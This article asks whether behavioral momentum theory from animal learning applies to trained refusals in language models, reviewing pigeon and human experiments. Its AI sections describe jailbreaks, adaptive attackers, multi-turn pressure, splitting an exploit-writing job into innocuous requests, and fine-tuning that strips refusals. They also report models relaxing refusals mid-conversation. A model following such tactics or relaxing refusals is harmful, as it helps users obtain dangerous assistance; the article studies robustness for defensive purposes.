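# Do Behavioral Momentum Theory's Predictions Hold for Trained Refusals in Language Models?

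## Trained refusals and what disrupts them

Behavioral momentum theory is an account from learning psychology of why some behaviors survive disruption better than others. It grew out of experiments on pigeons, and researchers have since repeated the main results with goldfish, rats and people. *Behavioral Momentum Theory* (Podlesnik and DeLeon, 2015) attributes persistence to the amount of reward a learner has received in a given setting, not to how often the behavior occurs there.

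Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn behaviors through reward, including refusal. Developers train them to decline requests for help with things like fraud, weapons and cyberattacks, and some users work hard to get that help anyway. If the theory carried over from animals to these refusals, developers could make them harder to disrupt by changing when and where training gives reward, even if the model still refused as often as before.

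### How a model comes to refuse

A language model's refusals come mostly from training that follows its first and longest stage, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. A model fresh from that first stage has little tendency to refuse anything, and will often continue a request for a scam email much as it would continue a recipe.

One part of that training is supervised fine-tuning. The developer gathers requests and pairs each with a good answer, which for a harmful request is often a refusal. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more likely. At this stage the model learns by imitating the example answers, not from scores on its own attempts.

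In reinforcement learning the model writes answers of its own, something scores them, and training shifts the weights toward the answers that scored well. The score may start with people, who compare pairs of answers and whose choices serve to train a second network that predicts what they would prefer. It may come from another AI model that judges each answer against written principles, or from fixed rules, such as a checklist on which any answer to a certain kind of request must decline and must not lecture. Developers mix these sources. They also train on attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts meant to break refusals and put some of those prompts into training, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

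A model can refuse part of a conversation, or even part of a single request, and still help with the rest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example from tests of covert influence campaigns. The model helped with the legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but declined to produce a coordinated posting schedule and backfilled account histories, which would have disguised the campaign's accounts as independent voices.

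The refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that declined everything would score 100 percent, so developers also measure over-refusal, or how often a model declines harmless requests.

### Terms from the psychology of learning

When a dog begs at the dinner table and gets a scrap of food, the scrap is a reinforcer, a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more likely. The number of scraps per hour is the reinforcer rate, and how often the dog paws at someone's knee is the response rate. The context is the table with the family around it. The dog does not beg at the garden gate, where nobody has ever fed it. If the family stops handing out scraps, which psychologists call extinction, the begging fades over some days.

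Begging can also drop if visitors distract the dog or someone fills its bowl just before dinner. A disruptor is anything that tends to reduce an established behavior, including extinction. Resistance to change is how little the behavior declines under a disruptor, relative to its earlier level. It can be measured as the proportion of baseline, which is the level under disruption divided by the level just before. If the dog pawed 20 times a meal before the scraps stopped and 5 times after, its proportion of baseline is 0.25. A calmer dog that went from 8 to 4 has a proportion of 0.5, so its begging is more resistant to change, even though it begs less than the first dog both before and after.

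Some of this applies to language models fairly easily. In reinforcement learning, the reward score corresponds to the reinforcer, and the refusal rate corresponds to the response rate. Context is whatever in the input distinguishes one kind of situation from another, such as the topic, the language, or the system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before the user's first message). Developers already train refusals to depend on such signals. According to OpenAI, Astra learned to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

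Other parts fit badly. Supervised fine-tuning delivers no consequence for anything the model did, so anyone applying the theory has to decide whether an example refusal counts as a reinforcer and defend that choice. A refusal rate also can't exceed 100 percent, and good models are already close to that ceiling, whereas a pigeon's pecking rate has no obvious limit.

Extinction is the most awkward case because a released model normally does not learn from its conversations. A dog that begs at the table learns something from every meal without scraps, but a model whose weights are fixed can decline a million requests without reward and be just as likely to decline the next. For a refusal to undergo extinction, someone has to resume training the model under conditions where refusing is no longer rewarded.

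### Disruption by input and disruption by training

Disruptors of refusals therefore fall into two groups, according to whether the weights change.

While the weights stay fixed, only the input can disrupt a refusal. A user may bury a harmful request in a long, otherwise dull task that serves as a distraction. A conversation of many turns can also weaken a refusal, and developers cannot detect this with a single request. To test for it, Anthropic's policy experts write a persona with aims and tactics, a second Claude model plays it, and graders check whether the model under test behaved appropriately throughout. Reviewers of these conversations found that Claude Fable 5.1 "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn", though Anthropic adds that such lapses were not pervasive.

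Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, are another disruptor, written by people or other models to get past refusal training. A fixed set is convenient because every model faces the same prompts. An adaptive attacker reads each answer and changes its approach, which is closer to what a determined person does. For its adaptive tests, OpenAI gives the attacker a budget of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in every one. Under this strict standard, a model that withstood each attempt 99 percent of the time would withstand all of a hundred independent attempts only about 37 percent of the time. The budget is useful because it lets the amount of disruption vary, much as an experimenter can feed a pigeon a little or a lot before a session.

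Some attacks succeed without disrupting a refusal. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits for known software flaws. In ten of the breaks it reported, the testers had split the job into defensive or educational requests, which Anthropic's policy allows, and the model never saw the target or the overall aim. Four of those ten sessions ended in an exploit, always with help from a weaker model. No single request called for a refusal, so a theory of how refusals persist does not apply to these cases.

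The second group of disruptors changes the model's weights. A company may unintentionally weaken refusals by training a model further on its own customer service records. Someone with access to the weights may also remove refusals on purpose. Developers do something similar when they keep "helpful-only" variants without the usual safeguards, as Anthropic does, to learn what the underlying system can do. This group also includes extinction and any training that rewards compliance where earlier training rewarded refusal.

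Psychologists study distraction, overfeeding and extinction side by side, and behavioral momentum theory is meant to cover all three. In language models, the theory may hold for strange prompts but not for further training, or the reverse, because further training can overwrite the training behind a refusal, while a strange prompt leaves it intact.

### How firmly current refusals hold

Refusals hold well when nothing disrupts them. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests in seven languages, with the live product's extra safeguards switched off. The model's answers were harmless 94.67 percent of the time with no system prompt, and 99.53 percent of the time with the system prompt of the company's chat service. Over-refusal was 0 percent without the system prompt and 0.34 percent with it. The weights were identical, so the system prompt accounts for the difference of nearly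 five percentage points in harmless answers. These figures are from September, before Anthropic upgraded the model to Claude Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

These tests grade whether a response is harmless, which is not quite the same as whether the model refused. Many of the failures concerned illegal drugs, where the model tended to decline the explicit request and then give closely related practical details. In one case it would not name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict graders could mark that response as a failure, even though it would be a success in a count of refusals.

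Under attack the differences between models are much larger. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The difference may reflect a big gain in resistance to change, but it may also come partly from how the tests were built and how Astra was trained. Attacker models wrote the fixed prompts in the Astra system card to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says there that low scores for the older models are to be expected. If it assembled the cybersecurity set in the same way, the gap overstates Astra's advantage. Astra's training also included attacks, so a refusal that survives a familiar kind of attack may just be a refusal in a context the model has trained on. OpenAI checked for this by having an attacker that played no part in training write half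 of the fixed prompts, and Astra still refused at high rates.

Figures for child safety show how little a calm test can reveal. These are Anthropic's results for four models without a system prompt:

| Model | Harmless answers to single requests | Conversations handled appropriately throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 86% (± 4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 88% (± 3) |
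| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 88% (± 5) |

Dividing the second column by the first does not give a proportion of baseline, because the first column counts answers and the second counts whole conversations, which fail after a single slip. This difference alone does not explain the drop, since ten independent answers at 99.9 percent would still leave about 99 percent of conversations clean. The long conversations are harder in some other way, perhaps because the simulated user hides the purpose or offers an academic excuse for it. The differences between the models are within the margin of error, so the table gives no evidence that any of the four is more robust than the others.

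A model can also look robust simply because it refuses more of everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the reverse, a model more inclined to help overall. When working as an agent with software tools, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security work at the highest rate of the models compared and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. A higher refusal rate under attack is good evidence of resistance only if over-refusal has not also risen.

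Even the undisrupted refusal rate is noisier than it looks, because a single refusal is one draw from a distribution of responses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) took harmless requests that models had refused once and asked each of them four more times. The models usually refused again, but fairly often they did not. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of refusals that counted as movable ranged from 1.1 to 29.1 percent, depending on how the study treated answers that its two judges disagreed about. These were borderline cases, where some variation is expected, and refusals of plainly harmful requests are probably steadier.

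The same researchers looked at six requests from an earlier experiment. GPT-5 mini refused five of them on at least three tries out of four, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only one that often. A request that one model refuses reliably can be a borderline case for another.

### Equal refusal rates, unequal persistence

Suppose two models decline the same 98 out of 100 harmful requests when asked plainly, but under an identical set of jailbreaks one still declines 80 and the other 40. Their refusal rates on the plain requests would not have predicted this difference. Do such pairs exist, and if so, does the reward history in the contexts where the models learned to refuse explain the difference? Behavioral momentum theory and its competitors in psychology and machine learning each give a definite answer to the second question.

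The published figures cannot settle whether the theory's predictions hold for trained refusals, because developers seldom report how much reward a model received for refusing, or in which contexts, and they change many other things between models. No one appears to have tested the predictions directly, either. A December 2026 search of preprints for work connecting the theory to refusals found no such test.

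The nearest match in subject was *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025), which treats refusal as a process that shifts over a long conversation and cites earlier work in which single-turn tests did not show such shifts. The "pressure" variable in its formulas is a label that the researchers assigned from conversation logs. They explicitly decline to draw causal conclusions about training, which is where the theory would have to be tested.

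## The theory that persistence follows reinforcement in a context

John Nevin of the University of New Hampshire developed behavioral momentum theory and later extended it with Randolph Grace of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. In the theory, a learned behavior has a speed and a mass, and reward affects each through a different process. Two models that refuse equally often but persist unequally are like a tennis ball and a bowling ball rolling at the same speed. The same push slows the tennis ball far more because it has less mass, a difference their speeds alone wouldn't predict.

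### Velocity, mass and force

Nevin and Grace (2000) set out the full analogy with physics in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*. Response rate corresponds to velocity and a disruptor to an outside force. Behavioral mass determines how far a given disruptor lowers the response rate. Momentum in physics is velocity times mass, so a behavior that is both frequent and hard to disrupt has a lot of momentum.

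In Newton's second law, a given force changes the velocity of a heavy body less than that of a light one. For the behavioral version, Nevin and two coworkers proposed in 1983 to express the change as the logarithm of the proportion of baseline:

log(Bx/Bo) = −x/m

Here Bo is the response rate just before disruption, Bx is the rate during it, x is the size of the disruptor and m is behavioral mass. The minus sign is there because disruptors usually reduce behavior, which makes Bx/Bo less than 1 and its logarithm negative.

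The proportion of baseline was 0.25 for one begging dog and 0.5 for the calmer one. The base-10 logarithms of these proportions are −0.60 and −0.30, so if both dogs faced the same disruptor, the calmer dog's begging has twice the mass.

Logarithms make equal proportional losses count equally. Suppose some amount of free food halves a pigeon's pecking rate, and doubling the food halves it again, to a quarter of the original. The rate falls by 50 percentage points and then by 25, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale each drop is 0.30. The points therefore fall on a straight line with a slope of −1/m, so a larger mass m gives a shallower line.

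Disruptors have no common unit. An experimenter can measure one in grams of grain and another in hours of extinction, but cannot convert grams into hours. Nevin and his colleagues got around this by applying one disruptor to two behaviors and dividing one equation by the other, so that x cancels:

m1/m2 = log(Bx2/Bo2) / log(Bx1/Bo1)

The theory therefore predicts which of two behaviors will persist more under the same disruptor, but not how persistent either will be in absolute terms.

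So far this is only a definition of mass. If mass is whatever makes a behavior fall less, then explaining a small fall by a large mass is circular. The theory becomes testable when it ties mass to the reinforcers the animal receives in a context, which the experimenter controls.

### Two contexts for one pigeon

The standard procedure is the multiple schedule. A hungry pigeon faces a small disk, called a key, which might light up red for a few minutes, go dark for a short time-out, then turn green, and so on through the session. Each color has its own rule for delivering grain. Once the pigeon pecks steadily under both colors, the experimenter applies the same disruptor to both and compares how far pecking falls under each.

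Because the comparison is within one bird and one session, differences in age, appetite or temperament cannot explain the result. The time-outs limit how much one context affects pecking in the other. The disruptor usually lasts only one or a few sessions, so that it does not become a new training condition.

The rule for delivering grain matters as well. If every tenth peck produced grain, a faster bird would get more, and nobody could separate the effect of pecking from the effect of eating. A variable-interval schedule lets the experimenter set the reinforcer rate almost independently of how fast the bird pecks. Grain becomes available after an unpredictable wait, and the next peck collects it, so a bird pecking 80 times a minute gets hardly more than one pecking 40 times.

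Nevin and Grace take their main example from a series of experiments that Nevin published in 1974. In the first, pigeons earned about 60 reinforcers an hour under one color and 20 under the other. Nevin then disrupted their pecking by giving them free food during the time-outs, in amounts that varied from test to test. Before the disruption, the birds pecked somewhat faster in the richer context. In the first hour of free food, they pecked less in both contexts, but the proportional drop was always smaller in the richer one.

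The fitted lines had slopes of about −0.10 in the richer context and −0.15 in the leaner one. The slope is −1/m, so the masses are 10 and 6.7. At three units of disruption, the equation gives 50 percent of baseline in the richer context and 35 percent in the leaner one.

Nevin's laboratory found the same ordering when the disruptor was feeding before the session or extinction, and other researchers found it with unpleasant disruptors. Bouzas (1978) gave pigeons intermittent electric shocks for pecking, equally often in both contexts, and pecking declined less in the richer one. Larger helpings of grain had much the same effect as more frequent ones.

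### How mass grows with reinforcer rate

In 1992 Nevin pooled every two-context experiment that his laboratory had run since 1965. The ratio of masses followed, roughly, a power law:

m1/m2 = (r1/r2)^b

In this equation, r1 and r2 are the reinforcer rates in the two contexts, and b measures how sensitive mass is to them. The best value for b was about 0.35, though it varied a good deal between experiments.

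The 1974 experiment had a reinforcer ratio of 3. With b at 0.35, the predicted mass ratio is 3 to the power 0.35, or 1.47, very close to the 1.5 calculated from the slopes. This agreement is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be, because Nevin used this experiment, among others, to estimate b. Nevin and Grace's summary graph also places the experiment's mass ratio at about 1.8, which would require an exponent near 0.54. The difference may come from different ways of averaging across birds. Podlesnik and DeLeon cite later work that puts b at about 0.5.

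Either value means strongly diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.35, doubling the reinforcers in a context adds about 27 percent to the mass. Doubling the mass takes about seven times as many reinforcers with that exponent, and four times as many with an exponent of 0.5.

Two explanations that don't rely on the physics could also account for the 1974 result. The pigeons pecked faster in the richer context, so perhaps faster habits last longer. Pecking also earned more food there, so perhaps reward strengthens the act that produces it, as most people would assume. Response rate, food earned by pecking and total food in the context all rose together in that experiment. To separate them, an experimenter has to add food to a context without letting the target behavior earn it.

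### Food that the pigeons had not earned

Nevin, Tota and colleagues did this in two experiments, reported in *Alternative Reinforcement Increases Resistance to Change* (1990), that remain the main evidence for the theory. In one, birds earned about 60 reinforcers an hour by pecking under both red and green. Under red, they also received extra food at unpredictable times, whatever they were doing.

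Free food of this kind should have opposite effects on two links that the theory distinguishes. It weakens the operant link between an act (pecking) and its consequence (food), because much of the food now comes without a peck. It strengthens the Pavlovian link between a signal (the red light) and what arrives with it (food), because more food arrives while the light is on. Free food should therefore have reduced persistence if persistence depended on the operant link, and increased it if persistence depended on the Pavlovian link.

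The pigeons pecked more slowly in the context with free food. When the researchers fed them before sessions, or stopped all food, pecking fell faster in the context without free food and ended up slower there than in the other context. In *The Momentum of Human Behavior in a Natural Setting*, Mace, Lalli and colleagues give figures for a representative bird in a condition where free food tripled the scheduled total. Before disruption, it pecked 44.0 times a minute without free food and 37.8 times with it. After extra feeding, the rates were 11.9 and 17.0, or 27 and 45 percent of baseline. These figures imply a mass ratio of about 1.6, which lies between the ratios expected for a threefold difference in food with exponents of 0.35 (1.47) and 0.5 (1.73).

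Free food might have an effect of its own, such as keeping a bird alert or near the key. To check for this, the experiment included conditions in which earned and free food under red added up to the same total as the earned food under green (Craig, Ringdahl and Sullivan, 2024, *Resistance to Change from Bench to Bedside (and Back Again)*). Resistance to change was then about equal, so it depended on the total amount of food rather than on whether some of it was free.

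Extinction is the most informative disruptor in this experiment. Under the other disruptors, the food schedules keep running, so a bird still receives more food in the richer context, and that food could be sustaining its pecking. In extinction, the bird receives no food in either context, so any difference in persistence between them has to come from what it learned earlier.

### Food for pecking something else

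The other 1990 experiment used food that the pigeons did earn, but by a different act. Three pigeons worked in a chamber with two keys. The right key was the target, and pecking the left key was the alternative. The colors of both keys signaled which of three contexts was in force:

| Context | Reinforcers per hour, target key | Reinforcers per hour, alternative key | Total | Target pecking before disruption | Resistance to change of target pecking |
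|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 15 | 45 | 60 | Lowest | High |
| Red | 15 | 0 | 15 | Slightly below white | Lowest |
| White | 60 | 0 | 60 | Highest | High, similar to green |

Richard Herrnstein's work on choice accounts for the rates before disruption. In his equation, response rate depends on the target's share of all the reinforcers available in the situation:

B = kr/(r + r0)

Here B is the response rate, r is the reinforcer rate for the target behavior, r0 is the reinforcer rate from all other sources, and k is the animal's maximum response rate. If grooming, exploring and other such activities are worth 5 reinforcers an hour to a pigeon, target pecking should reach 92 percent of its maximum under white (60 out of 65), 75 percent under red (15 out of 20) and 23 percent under green (15 out of 65). The 5 is invented, but the predicted order matches what the birds did.

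*The Momentum of Compliance* (Nevin, 1996) reports that every bird's target pecking was as persistent under green as under white, and less persistent under red. This held for all three disruptors: feeding before the session, a long session in which the birds ate their fill, and extinction. During extinction, target pecking started higher under red than under green but fell below it. This pattern fits the theory that persistence follows all the food in the context. If persistence simply followed response rate, target pecking would have been least persistent under green, where the birds pecked the target key least. If it followed only the food that target pecking earned, green and red would have tied, since target pecking earned 15 reinforcers an hour under each.

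The comparison of green with red is the strongest evidence for the theory. Target pecking earned the same amount of food in both contexts. The added food went to a rival behavior and made target pecking less frequent but harder to disrupt. This result is hard to explain if reward strengthens only the act that earns it.

Two other experiments separated response rate from persistence. Blackman (1968) used schedules that kept response rates similar while reinforcer rates differed, and a signal for unavoidable shock suppressed responding less in the richer context. In 1987 Nevin and two colleagues gave pigeons identical schedules on two side keys. One side key always preceded a period of frequent food on the center key, and the other preceded a period with no food. The birds pecked faster on the key that preceded no food, but their pecking was more persistent on the key that preceded frequent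 food, so persistence followed the predicted food rather than the response rate. The birds may have treated each side key and the period after it as one long signal.

Therapists often treat a child's disruptive behavior by rewarding something else, such as asking politely for attention. The theory predicts that this will reduce the disruptive behavior while the rewards continue but also give it more mass, because the rewards come in the same setting. It is harder to say how well the theory explains resurgence, the return of the old behavior when the new reward gets worse.

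### A context is rich or poor compared with others

The power law compares two contexts. Podlesnik and DeLeon also give a single-context form, which replaces m with the reinforcer rate raised to the power b. Taken literally, this form implies that a context with 60 reinforcers an hour has the same mass whatever happens in other contexts.

In an experiment Nevin published in 1992, pigeons always received 60 reinforcers an hour in one context and either 300 or 10 in the other. Pecking in the unchanged context was more persistent when the other context provided 10, which suggests that persistence doesn't depend only on the reinforcer rate in the context itself. Nevin and Grace account for this with a contingency ratio, which is the reinforcer rate in a context divided by the average rate over the whole session. A ratio of 1 means that food is as likely with the context's signal as without it,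 and a ratio above 1 means that food is more likely with the signal.

Two contexts in the same session share the same average, so it cancels when one ratio is divided by the other, and the simple power law works for comparisons. With an exponent of 0.35, the constant context should have about 0.57 times the mass of a partner with 300 reinforcers an hour, and about 1.9 times the mass of a partner with 10. Nevin also varied the time-outs between contexts from two seconds to two minutes. This changed the session average and the birds' response rates but had little effect on relative persistence, as expected if the average cancels.

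On this account, behavior is more persistent in one context than in others only if that context's signal marks better reward than usual. Adding reward in every context does not create that difference.

### Preference as another measure of mass

Physicists can find a body's mass by pushing it or by weighing it and get the same answer. Nevin and Grace proposed preference as a behavioral equivalent of weighing. In their procedure, a pigeon pecks at two white keys, each leading to a context with its own color and schedule. The share of pecks each white key receives measures how strongly its context attracts the bird.

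Preference behaves much like persistence. Pigeons prefer contexts with more frequent food, largely regardless of how fast they peck there. Neuringer (1969) found them indifferent between a context where they had to peck for food and one where the same food arrived free after the same delay, even though they rarely pecked in the second. Grace and Nevin later measured preference and resistance to change in different parts of the same session and reported support for a power law linking the two.

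Measuring preference independently of persistence helps with the worry about circularity. If both follow the reinforcer rate, behavioral mass is more than another name for persistence. The extension to preference isn't essential to the theory, though, and an animal could prefer a context for reasons unrelated to how well its behavior there would resist disruption.

### Sorting cutlery in front of a television

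Pigeons tend to peck at any light that signals food, even when pecking cancels the food, and this tendency could have produced many of these results. Because the theory was built on experiments with pigeons, lights and grain, it might describe only this tendency, so tests on other species and other tasks are important.

Mace and colleagues, including Nevin, ran such a test in 1990 in a group home for adults with intellectual disabilities. Two men sorted red and green plastic cutlery, one for popcorn and the other for black coffee. The color of the cutlery was the context, and the disruptor was a nearby television playing clips from a music and dance program.

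In the first part, sorting one color earned a cup about once a minute, and sorting the other earned one about every four minutes. In the second part, sorting either color earned a cup once a minute, but one color also came with free cups about every 30 seconds. The table gives average rates over the two tests in each part.

| Man and context | Pieces sorted per minute, no television | With television | Proportion of baseline |
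|---|---|---|---|
| **Part 1** | | | |
| 38-year-old, cup every minute | 22.2 | 17.1 | 0.77 |
| 38-year-old, cup every four minutes | 21.9 | 11.4 | 0.52 |
| 45-year-old, cup every minute | 25.2 | 9.2 | 0.37 |
| 45-year-old, cup every four minutes | 25.4 | 3.4 | 0.13 |
| **Part 2** | | | |
| 38-year-old, earned cups only | 22.3 | 6.3 | 0.28 |
| 38-year-old, earned and free cups | 19.5 | 16.6 | 0.85 |
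| 45-year-old, earned cups only | 28.1 | 3.3 | 0.12 |
| 45-year-old, earned and free cups | 20.6 | 9.7 | 0.47 |

Part 1 closely resembles the hypothetical pair of models with equal refusal rates, because each man sorted the two colors at almost the same speed and a difference appeared only when the television was on. In Part 2, the free cups slowed sorting but made it more persistent, as free grain had done with the pigeons.

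The effects go in the predicted direction, but their sizes do not fit the pigeon power law well. In Part 1 the implied mass ratios are about 2.5 and 2, whereas an exponent of 0.35 predicts 1.6 for a fourfold difference in reinforcers. In Part 2 the ratios are nearly 8 for the younger man and nearly 3 for the older, whereas the prediction is about 1.5. The study had only two people and four sessions of television in each part, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The men also kept receiving cups while the television was on. More frequent cups may have drawn a man's attention back to the table, which would produce the same pattern without any lasting effect of earlier reward.

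Cohen (1996) repeated the free-reward experiment with college students at a typing task, using a puzzle book as the distraction. Nevin and Grace describe the results as similar to those from pigeons. Harper got the same result with rats pressing levers. Mauro and Mace used rats to repeat the experiment that rewarded an alternative behavior, and found the effect when lights marked the contexts but not when sounds did. Researchers have also found the free-reward effect in goldfish. Podlesnik and DeLeon cite studies with similar results when the added reward was of a different kind from the one that maintained the target behavior.

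*Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* (Costa, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) tested persistence in humans using effort as the disruptor. Students clicked a mouse for rewards in two signaled contexts, then had to press a spring-loaded button instead, which took about as much force as holding up seven kilograms. Four students worked for coins or snacks. When one context gave rewards about nine times as often as the other, they persisted more in the richer context, with a few exceptions. Three of the four had initially responded faster in the leaner context, so a higher response rate cannot explain the result.

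The same four students showed no such difference when the contexts differed in the size of the reward. Neither did three others who worked for money on a counter. For two of the four, a coin was worth 20 times as much in the richer context as in the leaner one. That ratio was larger than the one that had produced a difference when frequency varied, so the result was not due to the sizes being too similar. Pigeons usually persist more for larger helpings. In people, then, the evidence for the theory is better for the frequency of reward than for its size.

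### Where the pattern fails

Nevin described the theory's main conclusions as generalizations from data, always open to revision, and he and Grace listed several results that did not fit. In some experiments, for example, a drug reduced responding by similar proportions in rich and lean contexts, although other drug studies found the difference the theory predicts.

Food delivered within a context was another exception to the theory. Free food during the time-outs disrupts pecking less in a rich context than in a lean one, but several researchers found no consistent difference when they gave free food while the signal was on. Similarly, when Harper and McLean (1992) changed the reinforcer rate equally in two contexts with different reward sizes, pecking changed by equal proportions. They suggested that the theory reliably covers only external disruptors, which leave the rules of a context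 unchanged, and not internal ones, which alter them.

The distinction is useful, but some evidence does not fit it. Extinction changes the rules of a context as much as anything can, yet in multiple schedules it usually gives the result that the theory predicts. Harper later offered another explanation, that the same change in schedule may disrupt behavior more where the reward is larger, so the greater force could cancel the effect of the greater mass. That could be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the equation for comparing masses assumes that both contexts face the same force.

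Craig and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment that raises a different difficulty. Vargo and Ringdahl rewarded preschool children for simple tasks, using food in one context and tokens exchangeable for food in the other, on equal schedules. The children had liked both rewards equally. Work for tokens was more persistent under distraction or extinction, but work for food was more persistent when the children received some of the rewards before the session. If each behavior had a single mass, changing the disruptor should not have changed which one was more persistent.

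The kind of behavior a schedule requires can also affect persistence. Lattal (1989) had pigeons peck slowly in one context and quickly in the other, at equal reinforcer rates. The slow pecking was more persistent. Nevin replied that a disruptor may weaken a bird's habit of pausing as well as pecking, and that the two losses partly offset each other. He still claimed that response rate and persistence are unrelated, but only when the schedules require the same kind of behavior.

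The theory's dependence on alternating contexts may be its most important limit for anyone hoping to apply it outside the laboratory. Cohen, Riley and Weigle (1993) trained rats and pigeons on one schedule at a time for many sessions. Animals that had to respond 40 times for each reinforcer received reinforcers more often than animals that had to respond 160 times, but they were no more resistant to feeding before the session. When the researchers alternated the same schedules within a session, more frequent reinforcement mostly went with greater resistance, as the theory predicts. Some other single-schedule studies do find a link between reinforcer rate and persistence, and in 1996 Nevin could not explain why the results differed.

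Another question is whether the theory applies to behavior that can occur only in response to a request. A pigeon can peck whenever it likes, but a person can comply or refuse only when someone asks for something. Nevin addressed this question because therapists were already using the theory to improve compliance among people who ignored requests such as "take a shower". He proposed measuring the probability of compliance, or the delay before it, instead of its rate. In 1996 he knew of only two published experiments on resistance to change that had used such measures. In one of them, Elsmore (1971) gave animals brief trials in which they could complete a fixed number of responses, with a signal showing whether food was likely. When he abruptly raised the number required, the probability of finishing fell less on trials where the signal showed that food was likely.

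## Evidence against the theory and the accounts that compete with it

In behavioral momentum theory, the link between a response and its reward sets the response rate, while the amount of reward in the context sets persistence. Williams and Bell (2000), in *The uncertain domain of resistance to change*, argued that existing data contradict this division. They wrote that changing the link between a response and its food also changes persistence, even when the signal predicts the same amount of food. They also cited experiments in which preference and persistence diverged, which is a problem for the view that both measure behavioral mass.

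Nevin and Grace kept both assumptions in their reply to commentators in the same journal issue. They argued that raising response rate and strengthening persistence can be separate processes even when a reinforcer does both at the same time. They also continued to treat preference and persistence as independent measures of mass.

Nevin and Grace conceded more about the physics, accepting that response rate is an imperfect match for velocity because a moving body needs no help to keep moving, while pecking eventually stops without food. The analogy also fits poorly where behavior has no natural rate, as with accuracy. They even allowed that the metaphor might have served its purpose and could be set aside, but they would not give up the concept of mass, which for them summarizes what a learner has learned in a context.

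### Equal food, different persistence

Delaying food weakens the link between pecking and food without changing how much food a context provides. Podlesnik, Jimenez-Gomez and colleagues (2006) gave pigeons three colored contexts with the same variable-interval schedule. Food came immediately after the peck that earned it in one context, half a second later in another and three seconds later in the last. The delays were unsignaled. The birds pecked about equally fast for immediate food and for food delayed by half a second, and more slowly with the longest delay. Pecking was slightly but consistently less persistent with longer delays. If persistence depended only on the amount of food in a context, it should have been equal in all three.

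Other experimenters forced high or low response rates while keeping reinforcement equal. They often used a variable-ratio schedule in one context, which delivers food after an unpredictable number of responses and so encourages fast responding. They then set a variable-interval schedule in the other context to deliver food equally often.

Nevin, Grace and two coworkers ran this comparison in 2001, and the results went against the theory's strict form. Pigeons pecked faster under the ratio schedule but more persistently under the interval schedule. Birds whose pecking rates differed more between the two schedules also showed a bigger difference in persistence. The researchers concluded that response rate affects resistance to change.

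The two schedules also teach different patterns of pecking, which could explain the result even if the rate of pecking had no effect. Kuroda, Cook and Lattal (2018) addressed this by comparing rats that pressed a lever at high or low rates under identical variable-interval schedules. The slower rats were more persistent in extinction.

These findings agree with Lattal's earlier one that slow pecking outlasts fast pecking, but in the delay experiment the slowest pecking was the least persistent. Neither fast nor slow responding therefore reliably predicts persistence. The results are consistent with the theory's broader claim that more food in a context usually makes behavior there more persistent, but they contradict its claim that nothing else about the reward matters.

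### Momentum without a separate mass

In a 2000 commentary, Peter Killeen, a psychologist known for mathematical models of motivation, showed that momentum, the product of response rate and mass, is proportional to the total behavior a learner would produce across all levels of disruption. In the theory's equation, responding falls as Bo × 10^(−x/m), where x is disruption and m is mass, so the area under the curve is Bo × m divided by a constant.

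In *The basis of behavioral momentum in the nonlinearity of strength* (2018), Killeen and Nevin revised the theory's foundations, describing momentum as a nonlinear effect of motivation on the probability of responding. When a response is already very likely, more motivation adds little to its probability, so a disruptor has to remove more motivation to make a visible difference. The same loss of motivation reduces a less likely response more, because the curve relating motivation to probability is steeper there.

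Suppose a pigeon works for food 95 percent of the time in a rich context (odds of 20 to 1) and 75 percent of the time in a lean one (odds of 3 to 1). A disruptor that divides both odds by 10 reduces these figures to 67 percent and 23 percent. The proportions of baseline are then 0.70 and 0.31, even though the logarithm of the odds, called the logit, fell by the same amount in both contexts.

This seems to imply that the more frequent behavior is always the more persistent one, which the free-food experiments contradict. Killeen and Nevin avoid the problem by letting other responses compete with the target. If the bird in the rich context spends half its working time on something other than the target key, target pecking falls from 48 percent of its time before the disruption to 33 percent after. In the lean context, without that competition, it falls from 75 to 23 percent. The behavior that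 was less frequent before the disruption is more frequent after it, as it was for the pigeons in 1990.

Because Nevin was involved in the revision, it is hard to dismiss as an outsider's complaint. The revision keeps the main findings but drops the idea that mass is a basic property of behavior. It also makes measurement more important, because a difference between two behaviors in proportion of baseline may come from where each started on the curve.

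### When the size of the reward makes no difference

Larger rewards, like more frequent ones, should add to behavioral mass or to motivation. The students tested by Costa and colleagues persisted more where rewards came more often, but not where they were larger. Some of the rewards may have been too abstract, since three students worked only for money tallied on a counter, which they couldn't spend during the session.

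The last part of the study makes that unlikely. The four students who had worked for coins or snacks now worked for points, which they exchanged for money after the session. They earned about 80 to 90 rewards a session in the rich context and about nine in the lean one. All four persisted more in the rich context, except in one student's first test session. Varying how often students earned points on a counter could therefore change how much they persisted.

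The difference may still not reflect what the students had learned earlier. Rewards continued during the test at almost the same ratio, about ten to one, so students had more reason to keep pressing the stiff button in the rich context.

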